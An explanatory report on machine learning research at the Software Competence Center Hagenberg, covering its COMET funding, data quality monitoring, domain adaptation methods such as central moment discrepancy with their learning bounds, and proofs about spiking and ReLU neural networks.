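# Machine learning and data science research at the Software Competence Center Hagenberg

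## What is the Software Competence Center Hagenberg, and what does it model for industry?

The Software Competence Center Hagenberg (SCCH) is a non-university research centre in Upper Austria. Its staff develop machine learning and software methods with companies, many of them manufacturers. The centre began in July 1999 as an initiative of Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU), under the Austrian K plus programme. Since January 2008 it has been a COMET centre, which means that the Austrian state, a federal province and partner companies jointly fund it for a fixed period.

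COMET has two lines of centres, K1 and the larger K2, and SCCH belongs to K1. SCCH employed 100.56 full-time equivalents in May 2025, 83.64 of them scientists, according to its *COMET Factsheet*. The average K1 centre is smaller, with 67 full-time equivalents, according to the *COMET-Zentren Monitoringbericht 2024/2025* (2026) from the Austrian Research Promotion Agency (FFG), which manages COMET.

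### Owners, funding and people

JKU, Upper Austrian Research GmbH and an association of the partner companies each own a third of SCCH. Any company that wants to join a COMET project at SCCH must first join the association, for a single fee of 3,200 euros. JKU is also a scientific partner, and seven of its institutes take part in the current programme, including those for machine learning and signal processing. Many papers list both JKU and SCCH, as one would expect given that the university founded the center, owns part of it and does research with it.

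Two researchers are especially important to the rest of this report. Bernhard Moser, a mathematician and for many years research director at SCCH, works on the theory of neural networks and on ways to measure the distance between two signals. Bernhard Nessler studied how networks of spiking neurons learn before moving into AI certification. He worked at JKU's Institute for Machine Learning and led research on deep learning and certification at SCCH. Rick Rabiser was the centre's scientific head in May 2025.

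The funding tops up what companies pay. SCCH's *COMET-Guideline*, a December 2024 brochure for prospective partners, gives an example for a large company. If the company pays 120,000 euros a year, public funds add 72,000, and SCCH does research worth 192,000. If the company's own employees also contribute work worth 40,000 euros, the public share rises to 96,000 and SCCH's part of the project to 216,000. In ordinary contract research, 120,000 euros would buy 120,000 euros' worth of work.

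In return, the company accepts that a COMET project normally involves several companies, lasts at least a year and takes at least two person-years of effort. Existing partners can veto a newcomer to their research field, so that competitors do not end up working together. Each company gets the right to use the results within its declared area of business. The work stops at a usable prototype, and SCCH will turn that into a finished product only under a separate contract.

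SCCH devotes part of the programme to what it calls strategic projects, which study the scientific groundwork for the company projects. Because of these projects, a centre that works partly on factory problems can also employ people to prove theorems. SCCH regularly consults its partner companies about their direction.

### What goes into a model, and what comes out

A model, in this work, is a function fitted to past records. For each product *i* a company has a list of measurements *xᵢ*, such as temperatures, pressures and machine settings, and a measured quality *yᵢ*, such as weight or electrical loss. A common way to fit the model is to choose the function *f* that makes the average squared error small:

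(1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*xᵢ*) − *yᵢ*)²

Once fitted, *f* estimates the quality of a product that nobody has yet tested. Records that pair measurements with a known quality are called labelled data. They often take the most work to collect, because someone has to weigh, cut open or test the product.

According to *SCCH* (2025), the entry for the 2019–2022 funding period in FFG's public database of funded projects, SCCH's data science covers fault diagnosis, quality inspection, predictive maintenance, and the understanding and optimisation of processes. The table shows what each typically involves in a factory.

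| Task | Measurements that go in | What the model predicts | What the company does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality inspection | Camera images, or sensor readings taken during production | Whether the part meets its specification | Removes the part, or saves a slow laboratory test |
| Fault diagnosis | Sensor readings and alarms from a machine that behaves oddly | Which component is probably at fault | Sends a technician with the right spare part |
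| Predictive maintenance | Vibration, current and temperature over weeks or months | When a component is likely to wear out | Replaces it during a planned stop |
| Process optimisation | Machine settings and the quality of earlier products | The quality that new settings would give | Picks the cheapest settings that still meet the specification |

A model that only recognises a pattern can be enough for the first row. In the last row, someone will change the settings based on the prediction, so the model has to be right about combinations that the factory has rarely or never tried. A model fitted to years of cautious operation may have very little data on those combinations. This is one reason why SCCH combines machine learning with mathematical modelling and optimisation, which can add knowledge that is missing from the records.

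SCCH's best-known example from 2015–2018 is the manufacture of power transformers, the large units that change voltage in the electricity grid. Manufacturers build them in small numbers, often to a single customer's order, and can confirm some properties only in the final test, when mistakes are expensive to correct. An early prediction from design and production data would let engineers adjust the unit during production or leave out a safety margin that requires extra copper and steel.

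According to FFG, SCCH's methods for optimising resources and processes proved particularly useful for products of this kind, which have complex quality dependencies, and several companies were testing or introducing the resulting technology. Siemens Energy's transformer business in Linz is one of SCCH's partners. The FFG entry is good evidence that companies found the methods worth trying, but it contains no error rates, savings or comparison with the engineers' earlier practice, so it is weak evidence of how much the companies gained.

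### The same part on another machine

Transformers also illustrate a problem that recurs throughout SCCH's later research. A company seldom has much labelled data for the exact product or machine it cares about, but it has data for a similar one. A made-up example is the easiest way to see whether that data helps.

Suppose a factory moulds a plastic part on machine A. A sensor records the pressure in the mould, and its readings run from 480 to 520 bar. From thousands of parts that workers have weighed, a model has learned that parts with a reading below 490 bar are too light. The factory then buys machine B, which makes the same part equally well, but its sensor sits in a different place and reads 30 bar lower. B's readings run from 450 to 490 bar, so the model, which doesn't account for the sensor's position, rejects nearly every part.

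The distribution of data in a setting is how often each kind of data point occurs there. Machine A, which supplied the model's training data, is the source domain. Machine B, where the factory wants to use the model, is the target domain. The difference between their distributions is called a domain shift. The model's arithmetic is correct, and it would score very well in a test on new parts from machine A.

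One remedy is to start again and weigh thousands of parts from B. It takes less work to weigh a few dozen, notice that the limit on B is near 460 bar, and correct the old model by 30 bar. This is the simplest form of transfer learning, which means using data or a model from one task or setting to learn another with less data. When the task stays the same and only the data distribution changes, as here, researchers call it domain adaptation, which the next section covers.

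If nobody has weighed any parts from B, an engineer could still compare the average readings, 500 bar on A and 470 on B, and shift the readings until the averages match. In this example that gives the right answer. But if B's sensor were fine and B really did produce at lower pressure, so that many of its parts were too light, the same correction would hide the defect. The engineer can't distinguish these two cases from the readings alone and needs other information, such as the weights of a few parts or knowledge of how the machines are built.

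Real cases have dozens or hundreds of sensors rather than one, and the shift is rarely a constant. Deep neural networks can in principle learn such complicated relations, but they need a lot of labelled data, which the factory lacks. According to FFG's entry, the first of SCCH's three flagship topics for 2019–2022 was deep transfer learning for industrial applications with scarce labelled data. The other two were privacy and security when several parties train a model together in computing clouds, and the use of AI to analyse software.

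Under the same plan, the centre moved somewhat from application towards theory. SCCH announced that AI would play a larger part than in 2015–2018, that the strategic share of its projects would rise, and that their average technology readiness level, measured on a scale from basic principle to proven product, would fall moderately.

### Watching the data

A domain shift is a change in data that are otherwise sound. Factories also have a lot of faulty data, such as zeros from a sensor after a power cut, a temperature entered in the wrong unit, or a batch with no serial number. Cleaning the data once before training does not solve this, because the model keeps receiving new data while it is in use.

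Lisa Ehrlinger, a computer scientist who worked at both SCCH and JKU, studied data quality. *A DaQL to Monitor Data Quality in Machine Learning Applications* (2019), which she wrote with colleagues, presented a tool called DaQL (Data Quality Library). Users define conditions that valid data must meet, and the tool reapplies them as new records arrive to catch errors before they affect many predictions. The researchers tested it in a machine learning application at Siemens.

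For the moulding machine, such conditions might require that each part has a pressure reading, that the reading lies between 0 and 2,000 bar, and that no two parts share a serial number. These checks would detect a dead sensor at once but would miss the move from machine A to machine B, since 465 bar is a valid pressure. Detecting that move requires comparing whole distributions rather than checking records one at a time. A factory needs both rule-based monitoring and domain adaptation because they deal with different failures.

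In *A Survey of Data Quality Measurement and Monitoring Tools* (2022), Ehrlinger and the JKU researcher Wolfram Wöß found 667 data quality tools and closely examined how well 13 of them could summarise a data set, measure its quality, and keep monitoring it automatically.

Data quality is also the first difficulty described in *AI System Engineering—Key Challenges and Lessons Learned* (2021), in which Lukas Fischer, Ehrlinger and several SCCH colleagues reviewed their projects. They followed the development of a machine learning system from data and model building to software engineering and deployment, and found a gap between theory and practice at each stage.

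The gap is clearest in model building. The standard theory of learning assumes that the data met in use follow the same distribution as the training data, and the moulding example shows how easily factory conditions break that assumption. In software engineering, a learned system's behaviour depends on its data as well as its code. Retraining can change the system even when the code stays the same, so the usual ways of testing and documenting changes are insufficient. Deployment is also difficult because a network trained on powerful computers may have to run on a small device inside a machine, with limited memory and power. Fischer and colleagues also counted confidentiality and ethics among the difficulties, since a model trained on one company's data can reveal something about that data to another company.

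For each difficulty they described their own work, including data monitoring, domain adaptation, automatic code documentation and a set of tools for fitting networks onto small devices. These are the experiences of one centre, so they show that the difficulties are real but not how common they are elsewhere. The paper is a better guide to SCCH's own priorities, since most of its topics reappear in the programme that began two years later.

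### INTEGRATE, and what comes after 2026

That programme is INTEGRATE, which runs from January 2023 to December 2026. Its premise is that companies can no longer develop AI and ordinary software separately. FFG's *INTEGRATE* (2026) lists four research goals. The first concerns new kinds of hardware, especially quantum computers and neuromorphic computers, whose design imitates nerve cells. The second is AI systems that can move from one setting to another or combine several approaches, a goal that continues the previous period's work on transfer learning. The third is software engineering with little or no hand-written code. The fourth is to ensure that systems meet standards and regulations on reliability, security, resource use and ethics, before and after deployment.

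This last goal has only recently become a headline goal. In the plan for 2019–2022, trustworthiness was a keyword, and the flagship topics dealt with privacy and security. By 2023 SCCH had a research area called Integrated Monitoring and Diagnosis, with projects on AI regulation and security, the monitoring of running systems, and tools for ensuring compliance with standards. SCCH's *INTEGRATE*, a set of slides from that year, lists 12 COMET projects with 23 company partners, as well as 19 internationally and 29 nationally funded projects outside the main COMET programme. Two COMET modules, separately funded research projects attached to a centre, were also running. One of them, S3AI, produced much of the mathematics discussed later.

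INTEGRATE would continue through a second funding period rather than a new programme. K1 centres from its call can run for eight years in two four-year periods, and SCCH planned from the start for a second period from 2027 to 2030. That period depends on an evaluation in the last year of the first. Under FFG's *Leitfaden Zwischenevaluierung* (2025), outside experts and FFG's own read the centre's application and then question its staff in a meeting of about six hours. They judge each centre on its own record, without ranking it against others. Of 100 points, up to 40 go to the quality of the research and up to 25 to its use, mostly its economic value to companies. Centres that have been in COMET for more than 16 years, as SCCH has, must also plan to earn at least 30 per cent of their funding outside the programme.

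The funders have very probably approved a second period for INTEGRATE, SCCH's COMET programme, at the maximum amount, but this is an inference from the funding totals and not a named award. In November 2026 the Austrian innovation ministry announced 96 million euros of public money for eight COMET centres, in BMIMI's *96 Millionen Euro für acht österreichische COMET-Forschungszentren*. INTEGRATE's call has exactly eight K1 centres, and in the second period each can receive at most 8 million euros from the state and 4 million from its province, so the total matches the maximum for all eight. FFG's *The COMET Network* (2026), a list dated 1 July 2026, shows INTEGRATE ending in December with no second period, but it also shows none for four other centres whose programmes end on the same day, so the omission is weak evidence against approval.

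SCCH's COMET funding includes a module on quantum algorithms for industry that began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2029.

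## How can a model trained on one dataset work on another?

The engineer in the moulding example could correct machine B's readings by hand, but this is impractical with hundreds of sensors or with photographs. Researchers at SCCH and JKU therefore developed ways for a neural network to learn the correction during training. They mostly studied unsupervised domain adaptation, in which the source data have labels but the target data do not.

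### Training on two datasets at once

The network has two parts. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and a classifier predicts a label from those features. Training repeats four steps:

1. The computer runs some labelled source examples through the whole network and measures the prediction error.
2. It runs some unlabelled target examples through the feature extractor.
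3. It measures how far apart the two distributions of features are.
4. It adjusts the network slightly to reduce the sum

source error + *w* · distance(source features, target features)

The researcher chooses the weight *w*. Setting *w* to 0 gives ordinary training on the source data. A larger *w* pushes the network towards features that look alike in both domains, in the hope that a classifier that works on the source features will also work on the target features. If *w* is too large, the features lose information that the classifier needs. In the extreme case, the extractor gives every input the same features, which makes the distance zero and the classifier useless.

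### Central moment discrepancy

The distance in step 3 can take many forms. *Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks via Moment Alignment* (Zellinger, Moser and colleagues, 2017) uses the central moment discrepancy (CMD), which compares the means of two distributions and then their higher central moments. Werner Zellinger was at JKU at the time, and three of the six authors, including Moser, were at SCCH.

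The central moment of order *j* is the average of (*X* − mean)ʲ. Order two is the variance, order three measures asymmetry, and order four gives extra weight to values far from the mean. For distributions *P* and *Q*, the CMD up to order *k* is

CMDₖ(*P*, *Q*) = *a*₁‖mean(*P*) − mean(*Q*)‖ + Σⱼ₌₂ᵏ *a*ⱼ‖*c*ⱼ(*P*) − *c*ⱼ(*Q*)‖

where *c*ⱼ lists the central moments of order *j*, ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector, and the *a*ⱼ are weights. If all features lie between 0 and 1, the weights can all equal 1.

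Suppose a single feature takes the values 0.4 and 0.6 equally often in the source domain, and 0.2 and 0.8 equally often in the target domain. Both means are 0.5, so comparing them reveals no difference. The variances are 0.01 and 0.09. The third central moments are both zero because the distributions are symmetric, and the fourth are 0.0001 and 0.0081. The CMD up to order four is therefore 0 + 0.08 + 0 + 0.008 = 0.088.

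The variance alone would have revealed the difference here, but it doesn't always. If the target feature takes the values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8, its mean and variance equal those of the source. Only the fourth moment differs, at 0.0004 against 0.0001, so the CMD is just 0.0003. Such small contributions are typical of higher moments, and Zellinger and colleagues proved that the largest possible contribution of each order shrinks as the order rises. In their tests, accuracy hardly changed between three and seven moments, but was often worse with only one or two.

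The CMD subtracts the mean for stability. A raw moment, the average of *X*ʲ, changes whenever the mean changes, so one small shift adds to a raw-moment distance at every order. Zellinger and colleagues compared a U-shaped distribution with a copy of itself shifted by 0.02, and with a bell curve that had the same mean as the original. The bell curve was closer to the original under several raw-moment distances, while the shifted copy was closer under the CMD, though only narrowly.

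### How accurate was it?

The researchers tested CMD on product reviews, photographs of objects and images of digits, and compared it with three common alternatives. CORAL matches the variances of features and the correlations between them. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the similarity between pairs of examples, within and across the domains. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) trains a second classifier to tell source features from target features, and trains the feature extractor to make the two indistinguishable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the target domain.

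| Source and target | No adaptation | CORAL | MMD | DANN | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, average of 12 pairs of product categories | 75.2 | 76.7 | 78.1 | 76.3 | 79.8 |
| Office objects, average of 6 pairs of image sources | 67.9 | 72.1 | 71.3 | 74.3 | 71.7 |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 66.7 | 69.4 | 76.9 | 76.7 | 84.5 |
| Handwritten digits to the same digits on coloured backgrounds | 70.9 | 77.3 | 71.1 | 73.9 | 85.0 |
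| Computer-generated digits to house numbers | 80.9 | 83.6 | 88.0 | 91.1 | 85.5 |

For the reviews, the network had to predict whether a customer gave a product at least four stars. It trained on 2,000 labelled reviews from one category, such as books, and 2,000 unlabelled reviews from another, such as kitchen appliances. CMD was the most accurate method on 11 of the 12 category pairs. This is the fairest comparison with MMD and CORAL, because all three used the same network. For the photographs and digits, many of the results for the other methods came from other papers, which used different networks or training settings.

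DANN did better where the domains differed greatly, as when the source photographs were catalogue images on white backgrounds. CMD needed little tuning, which is useful when there are no target labels to tune with. The researchers used five moments and *w* = 1 in every test, whereas MMD's accuracy depended more on its settings. These results were good for 2017 and came from networks that are small by today's standards.

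### What can a proof guarantee?

A learning bound is a proved upper limit on a model's error under stated assumptions. Zellinger, Moser and Saminger-Platz (2020), in *On generalization in moment-based domain adaptation*, derived one for methods that match moments. By then Zellinger was at SCCH with Moser, while Susanne Saminger-Platz was at JKU. They started from an earlier result by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and others:

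target error ≤ source error + *L*¹ distance + *J*

The *L*¹ distance is the total area between the two density curves. *J* is the joint error, the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single available classifier can reach.

Similar moments alone don't make the *L*¹ distance small. Two very narrow bell curves can have almost the same mean and the same variance, and still barely overlap. The theorem therefore covers only "smooth high-entropy" densities, which meet three conditions:

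- The density is almost as spread out as its moments allow. Formally, its entropy is within *ε* of the maximum for any density with the same moments up to order *m*.
- The logarithm of the density stays within fixed limits, which rules out tall spikes and regions of almost zero density.
- For each feature, the *m*-th derivative of the log-density is also limited, which rules out rapid wiggles.

Let Δ be the total difference between the two domains' moments, computed with suitably scaled polynomials. If Δ is at most 1/(2*C*(*m* + 1)), then

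target error ≤ source error + √(2*C*) · Δ + √(8*ε*) + *J*, with *C* = 2*e*^((3*m*−1)/2)

With five moments, √(2*C*) is about 66, and Δ must be below about 0.00004. Estimating the moments from samples adds further terms, which shrink as the samples grow. Zellinger, Moser and Saminger-Platz worked out a case with five features and a small classifier. The bound requires 6.3 billion examples from each domain and a CMD below 10⁻¹¹, and it then holds with a probability of at least 80 per cent.

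The review experiment had 2,000 examples from each domain, so the bound can't guarantee a result like that one. It is useful because it identifies the conditions under which matching moments makes sense. The practical version of CMD compares each feature separately, so it can't distinguish two features that rise together from two that move in opposite directions. One of these conditions, the entropy condition, excludes such cases by requiring the features to be nearly independent. In the digit tests, a variant of CMD that also compared pairs of features raised the average accuracy from 85.0 to 86.6 per cent.

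### Matched features with different labels

The joint error *J* is a more serious difficulty, because nobody can calculate it without target labels. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows with a short example how *J* can make a model fail even when its features match perfectly.

Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 below it. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above it. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no mistakes in either domain. If the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their CMD is zero at every order. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the source features and the lower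 half of the target features, so a classifier that uses these features and makes no mistakes on the source will mislabel every target input.

This is consistent with the learning bound, since *J* was 0 for the original inputs and is 1 for the new features. A low source error and a small CMD are therefore not enough to show that the adaptation worked.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that matching features forces some error when the labels have different frequencies in the two domains. If a factory adapts a classifier from a machine with 2 per cent defective parts to one with 10 per cent, and the features are identically distributed on both, the classifier will flag the same share of parts on each machine. Its two error rates must then add up to at least 8 percentage points.

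An older result applies to every method that uses no target labels. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examined three assumptions: that the unlabelled distributions are similar, that some available classifier does well in both domains, and that the same input has the same label probabilities in both (known as covariate shift). They proved that if either of the first two fails, the remaining assumptions can't guarantee success. Matching moments helps make the distributions similar, but whether a good common classifier exists again depends on *J*.

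Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, which factories often have plenty of. The easiest safeguard is still to label a few dozen target examples and check the adapted model on them.

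### Choosing the weight without target labels

Choosing the weight *w* is a related problem. With target labels, a researcher could train a model for each of several weights and keep the most accurate one. *The balancing principle for parameter choice in distance-regularized domain adaptation*, presented by Zellinger, Shepeleva and colleagues at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, proposed a way to choose the weight without them. Three authors, including Moser, were at SCCH, three others, including Nessler, were at JKU, and two were at an institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences.

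They start from an error bound with two parts. *D*(*w*) measures the distance between the domains and usually falls as the weight *w* grows. *E*(*w*) contains the source error and the joint error, and may rise. A good weight balances the two, but *E*(*w*) depends on the missing labels.

The method gets around this by measuring how often two models disagree on the target data, which requires no labels. Two models that are both usually right can't disagree often. The algorithm goes through the weights from smallest to largest and accepts *w*ᵢ if, for every smaller weight *w*ⱼ,

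disagreement between models *i* and *j* ≤ *D*(*w*ⱼ) · (2 + 2*B*/*D*(0))

where *B* is an upper limit on *E*. More disagreement than this is a sign that *w*ᵢ has passed the balance point. The algorithm returns the largest accepted weight.

Under further assumptions, the chosen model's error is at most a constant times the lowest value of the error bound. With *B* = 3, which the researchers used in one setting, and *D*(0) = 1, that constant is at least 12. If the lowest bound were 10 per cent, the theorem would guarantee at best an error of no more than 120 per cent. Because this guarantee is so weak, the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

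The researchers tried 12 weights, from 0 to 10,000, with MMD, DANN and CMD. They compared the balancing principle with importance weighted validation (IWV), which estimates the target error from labelled source examples by giving more weight to those that resemble the target data. Deep embedded validation (DEV) does this with the network's features and reduces the estimate's random variation. Both can fail when the target domain contains inputs that never occur in the source domain, a case that the balancing principle allows.

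On the Amazon reviews, the average error was 23 per cent with the balancing principle, 26 per cent with IWV and 27 per cent with DEV. It was 28 per cent without adaptation and 22 per cent with the best weight chosen in hindsight. On an artificial dataset with little overlap between the domains, the error was 16 per cent with the balancing principle, 19 per cent with IWV and 23 per cent with DEV. On a set of images in six styles, the balancing principle did only about as well as the other methods.

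### Combining models instead of picking one

*Addressing Parameter Choice Issues in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Aggregation* (Dinu, Holzleitner and colleagues, 2023) combines all the models instead of picking one and wasting the work that went into the others. Most of the researchers were at JKU, and Zellinger had moved to the Academy of Sciences. Moser was the only author from SCCH, whose COMET module S3AI helped fund the work.

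The combined model is a weighted sum, *f* = *c*₁*f*₁ + … + *c*ₗ*f*ₗ. If target labels were available, ordinary least squares would give the best coefficients *c*. Without them, the method estimates the density ratio *β*(*x*), which is how much more common an input *x* is in the target domain than in the source. It then calculates

*c* = *G*⁻¹*g*

Each entry of the matrix *G* measures how strongly two models' predictions agree on the target data. Each entry of *g* measures how well one model's predictions match the source labels, with every example weighted by *β*(*x*).

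For large samples, the combined model's avoidable error is at most about twice that of the best possible combination. This guarantee is much tighter than the balancing principle's, but it again requires covariate shift and a limit on *β*, assumptions that the balancing principle avoided. It also ignores any error in estimating *β*. Ben David and colleagues had shown that this kind of reweighting can greatly improve learning in one task and badly damage it in another, even when the two tasks cannot be distinguished using the available data.

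Dinu and colleagues trained 16,680 models using 11 adaptation methods and seven datasets. Their combination beat IWV and DEV on all seven. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on five of them. The last column gives the accuracy of the best single model, which can only be identified using target labels.

| Dataset | IWV | DEV | Majority vote | Weighted combination | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
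| Amazon reviews | 77.2 | 76.4 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 78.1 |
| Sleep stages from brain signals | 70.0 | 66.0 | 72.9 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| Human activity, smartphones (UCI-HAR) | 77.4 | 76.5 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 85.0 |
| Human activity, mixed devices (HHAR) | 74.6 | 72.2 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Human activity, accelerometers (WISDM) | 73.6 | 72.6 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 77.1 |

A plain majority vote has no such guarantee, but it comes within two points of the weighted combination in every comparison and beats it in two. Most of the gain seems to come from using all the models rather than from the exact coefficients.

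The same study shows that newer methods had overtaken CMD by 2023. With the weighted combination, at least one other adaptation method beat CMD on each of these five datasets. The gap was 0.3 points on the reviews and about six on UCI-HAR and HHAR. CMD had become one of several standard methods used in comparisons.

Large language models have since changed the problem. Dinu (2024) points out in the JKU doctoral thesis *Parameter Choice and Neuro-Symbolic Approaches for Deep Domain-Invariant Learning* that retraining a model with more than 100 billion parameters is often too expensive, or impossible because its owner keeps the parameters private. The alternative is to put a few labelled examples from both domains into the prompt. CMD and the balancing principle act during training, so they can't help when a model can't be retrained, but they remain usable for the small models that factories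 train on their own sensor data.

### Transfer in manufacturing

The researchers also applied moment matching to factory data. *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (Zellinger, 2020), a JKU thesis that Moser co-supervised, includes a method for cyclical manufacturing, in which a machine repeats an operation and its sensors record a time series each time. The method learns from several source domains at once and transforms their time series so that the averages agree. A regression model fitted to the transformed series can then make predictions for a setting that contributed no training data.

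This task is harder than adapting to unlabelled target data. The method uses only the first moment, which is the easiest to estimate from few examples, and it outperformed several standard regression methods on real production data. SCCH contributed a large share of the work. Zellinger credits the details of the algorithm to his co-authors' many years of industrial work, and most of the implementation of the experiments to Thomas Grubinger and Michael Zwick of SCCH. The thesis also covers the calibration of chemical measuring instruments. A method developed mainly by SCCH's Ramin Nikzad-Langerodi outperformed standard alternatives on two real datasets, using only unlabelled data from the new instrument.

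SCCH has also worked with the machine builder TRUMPF Maschinen Austria to collect data from sheet-metal processing. According to Die Macher's *Kooperation zwischen Trumpf Maschinen und SCCH*, they aim to use data from one production process to train AI that controls a similar one, which would avoid an expensive new data collection for each process. The article describes this plan for transfer learning but gives no results.

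## What has SCCH proved about neural networks themselves?

Besides the learning bounds for domain adaptation, researchers at SCCH and JKU proved results about what happens inside a neural network, whatever its task. Much of this work was part of S3AI (Security and Safety for Shared Artificial Intelligence), a COMET module that ran from January 2020 to December 2023.

S3AI started from the observation that companies had begun to share trained models instead of data. According to JKU's *COMET-Modul Security and Safety for Shared Artificial Intelligence (S3AI)*, it aimed to keep training data private, protect models against adversarial attacks (inputs manipulated to cause a wrong answer), and guarantee that a system behaves as intended. The researchers planned to build these properties into a model's design using transfer learning, algebraic geometry and regularisation (extra terms in training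 that discourage unwanted solutions, as the CMD term does). JKU lists its own part, in *Security and Safety for Shared AI by Deep Model Design*, under algebra, geometry and computer algebra.

S3AI did not advance all its aims equally. On intended behaviour, it helped fund the work on domain adaptation, and papers on spiking neurons and the geometry of networks credit the project. SCCH also published methods for private learning in these years, partly funded by other projects. Manipulated inputs received the least attention. The geometry papers draw on other people's research into attacks, and Moser applied for a patent on assessing the integrity of neural networks in 2018, before S3AI began.

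### Neurons that fire at a threshold

An ordinary artificial neuron turns its inputs into one number. A spiking neuron receives pulses over time and sends its own pulse, called a spike, only when enough input has built up. Neuromorphic chips work this way and could use very little energy while their input stays constant.

Moser studied the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with Michael Lunglmayr of JKU. If time advances in steps, the neuron works like this:

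1. It adds the new input to its potential, the amount accumulated so far.
2. If the potential has reached the threshold *θ* in either direction, the neuron sends a spike. The spike's size is the largest whole multiple of *θ* that fits into the potential, with the same sign.
3. The neuron subtracts the spike from its potential.
4. Before the next step, the rest of the potential shrinks by a factor *β* between 0 and 1. If *β* = 1, there is no leak.

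The spikes are a coarse copy of the input, and the theorem limits how coarse. It measures the difference with the Alexiewicz norm, which the mathematician Andrzej Alexiewicz introduced in 1948 and which Moser and Lunglmayr extended to neurons with a leak. For a sequence *d*₁, *d*₂, … it is

‖*d*‖ = maxₙ |*β*ⁿ⁻¹*d*₁ + *β*ⁿ⁻²*d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ|

Without a leak, this is simply the largest running total, ignoring its sign. Moser and Lunglmayr (2024), in *Quantization in Spiking Neural Networks*, proved that for every input, however long,

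‖output − input‖ < *θ*

Take a threshold of 1, no leak, and the inputs 0.6, 0.7, −0.2 and 1.2.

| Step | Input | Potential before firing | Output | Potential after firing | Running total of input minus output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The largest running difference is 0.6, which is below the threshold. The last two columns agree, which shows the idea behind the proof. The running difference always equals what remains in the neuron, and step 3 always leaves less than one threshold. A leak doesn't change the argument, because it shrinks the running difference and the remainder by the same factor.

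The choice of norm matters here because a distance that adds up squared differences, as is common in this field, keeps growing as more spikes arrive. In simulations with 100 to 500 spikes, the error measured this way rose steadily, while the Alexiewicz error stayed below the threshold.

### The reset rule

In step 3, Moser and Lunglmayr subtract as many whole thresholds as fit into the potential, a rule they call reset-to-mod. Most models instead return the potential to zero after a spike or subtract a single threshold, however high the potential has risen.

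Suppose a single input of 2.7 arrives. Subtracting one threshold gives a spike of 1 and leaves 1.7, which breaks the bound. Reset-to-mod gives a spike of 2 and leaves 0.7. Large inputs occur in networks because each neuron adds up weighted spikes from many others. In Moser and Lunglmayr's simulations, subtracting one threshold also satisfied the bound as long as no input exceeded the threshold. With inputs up to 1.5 times the threshold, only reset-to-mod did, and the average error under the other two rules grew with the number of spikes. However, reset-to-mod requires neurons to send spikes of different sizes, which makes the model less biologically realistic.

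Moser, Werzi and Lunglmayr also state in *Integrate-and-Fire from a Mathematical and Signal Processing Perspective* (2025) that, without a leak, no other spike sequence within the same error has a smaller total size than the neuron's. For the inputs 1.5 and −1, the neuron sends 1 and then 0. The sequence 1, −1 would also stay within the error, but its total size is 2 instead of 1. The neuron keeps the total small by firing only when the running difference would otherwise reach the threshold, and then by the smallest amount that suffices. With a leak, this minimum is no longer guaranteed, but the neuron nearly always reached it in the simulations in Moser and Lunglmayr's *On the Sampling Sparsity of Neuromorphic Analog-to-Spike Conversion* (2024).

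### What a disturbance does to a whole network

A network passes spikes through many neurons, so an engineer also needs to know how an error at the input spreads. Moser and Lunglmayr (2024), in *Spiking Neural Networks in the Alexiewicz Topology*, started with one neuron. If someone adds a disturbance *ν* to its input, then

change in output ≤ *γ* · ⌈‖*ν*‖/*θ*⌉ · *θ*

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The factor *γ* is 1 without a leak. With one it lies between 2 and 3, and the researchers suspect that it is exactly 2.

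Even a tiny leak can nearly double the effect of a disturbance. In one example, the inputs are −1.5, 1 and 1.5, the threshold is 1, and the disturbance is 1, −1, 1, which has norm 1. Without a leak, the disturbance changes the outputs from −1, 0, 2 to 0, 0, 2, a change of norm 1. With a tiny leak, the undisturbed potential at the third step falls just short of 2, so the outputs change from −1, 0, 1 to 0, 0, 2, and the norm of the change is almost 2.

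For a feed-forward network, in which spikes travel only from earlier layers to later ones, the bound can be computed layer by layer. Each step multiplies the disturbances by the absolute values of the weights, adds them up, multiplies the sum by *γ* and rounds up. Moser and Lunglmayr illustrated this on a network of six neurons in three layers. Without a leak, a disturbance of norm 1 in the first input can contribute 1 to each neuron of the first layer. The weights of the second layer turn this into 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which round up to 1, 1 and 1, and the last neuron adds these up to get 3. The output therefore changes by at most 3 thresholds, no matter how many spikes the original input contained.

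This guarantee is loose. A disturbance of 0.01 also rounds up to 1, so the bound is again 3. The bound therefore cannot rule out a change in the output, however small the disturbance, and in a classifier one extra spike may be enough to change the answer. With a leak, the bound grows by a factor of 3 per layer, or about 59,000 over ten layers. The theorem is most useful for shallow networks without a leak and for hardware design, where it shows that if a neuron's threshold is too high by *ε*, its output differs from the intended one by at most 2*θ* + *ε*.

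Both theorems hold regardless of what the network has learned, even if its weights are random or it accepts every defective part. They limit how far the output can move, but not how far it is from the right answer. SCCH later turned to statistical testing to assess correctness.

### How ReLU networks divide their inputs

Most networks in use don't spike. Many are built from ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero. Each input has a binary code, with a 1 for every neuron whose result is positive and a 0 for every other neuron. All inputs with the same code form one region with flat sides, and within that region the network computes a linear function plus a constant.

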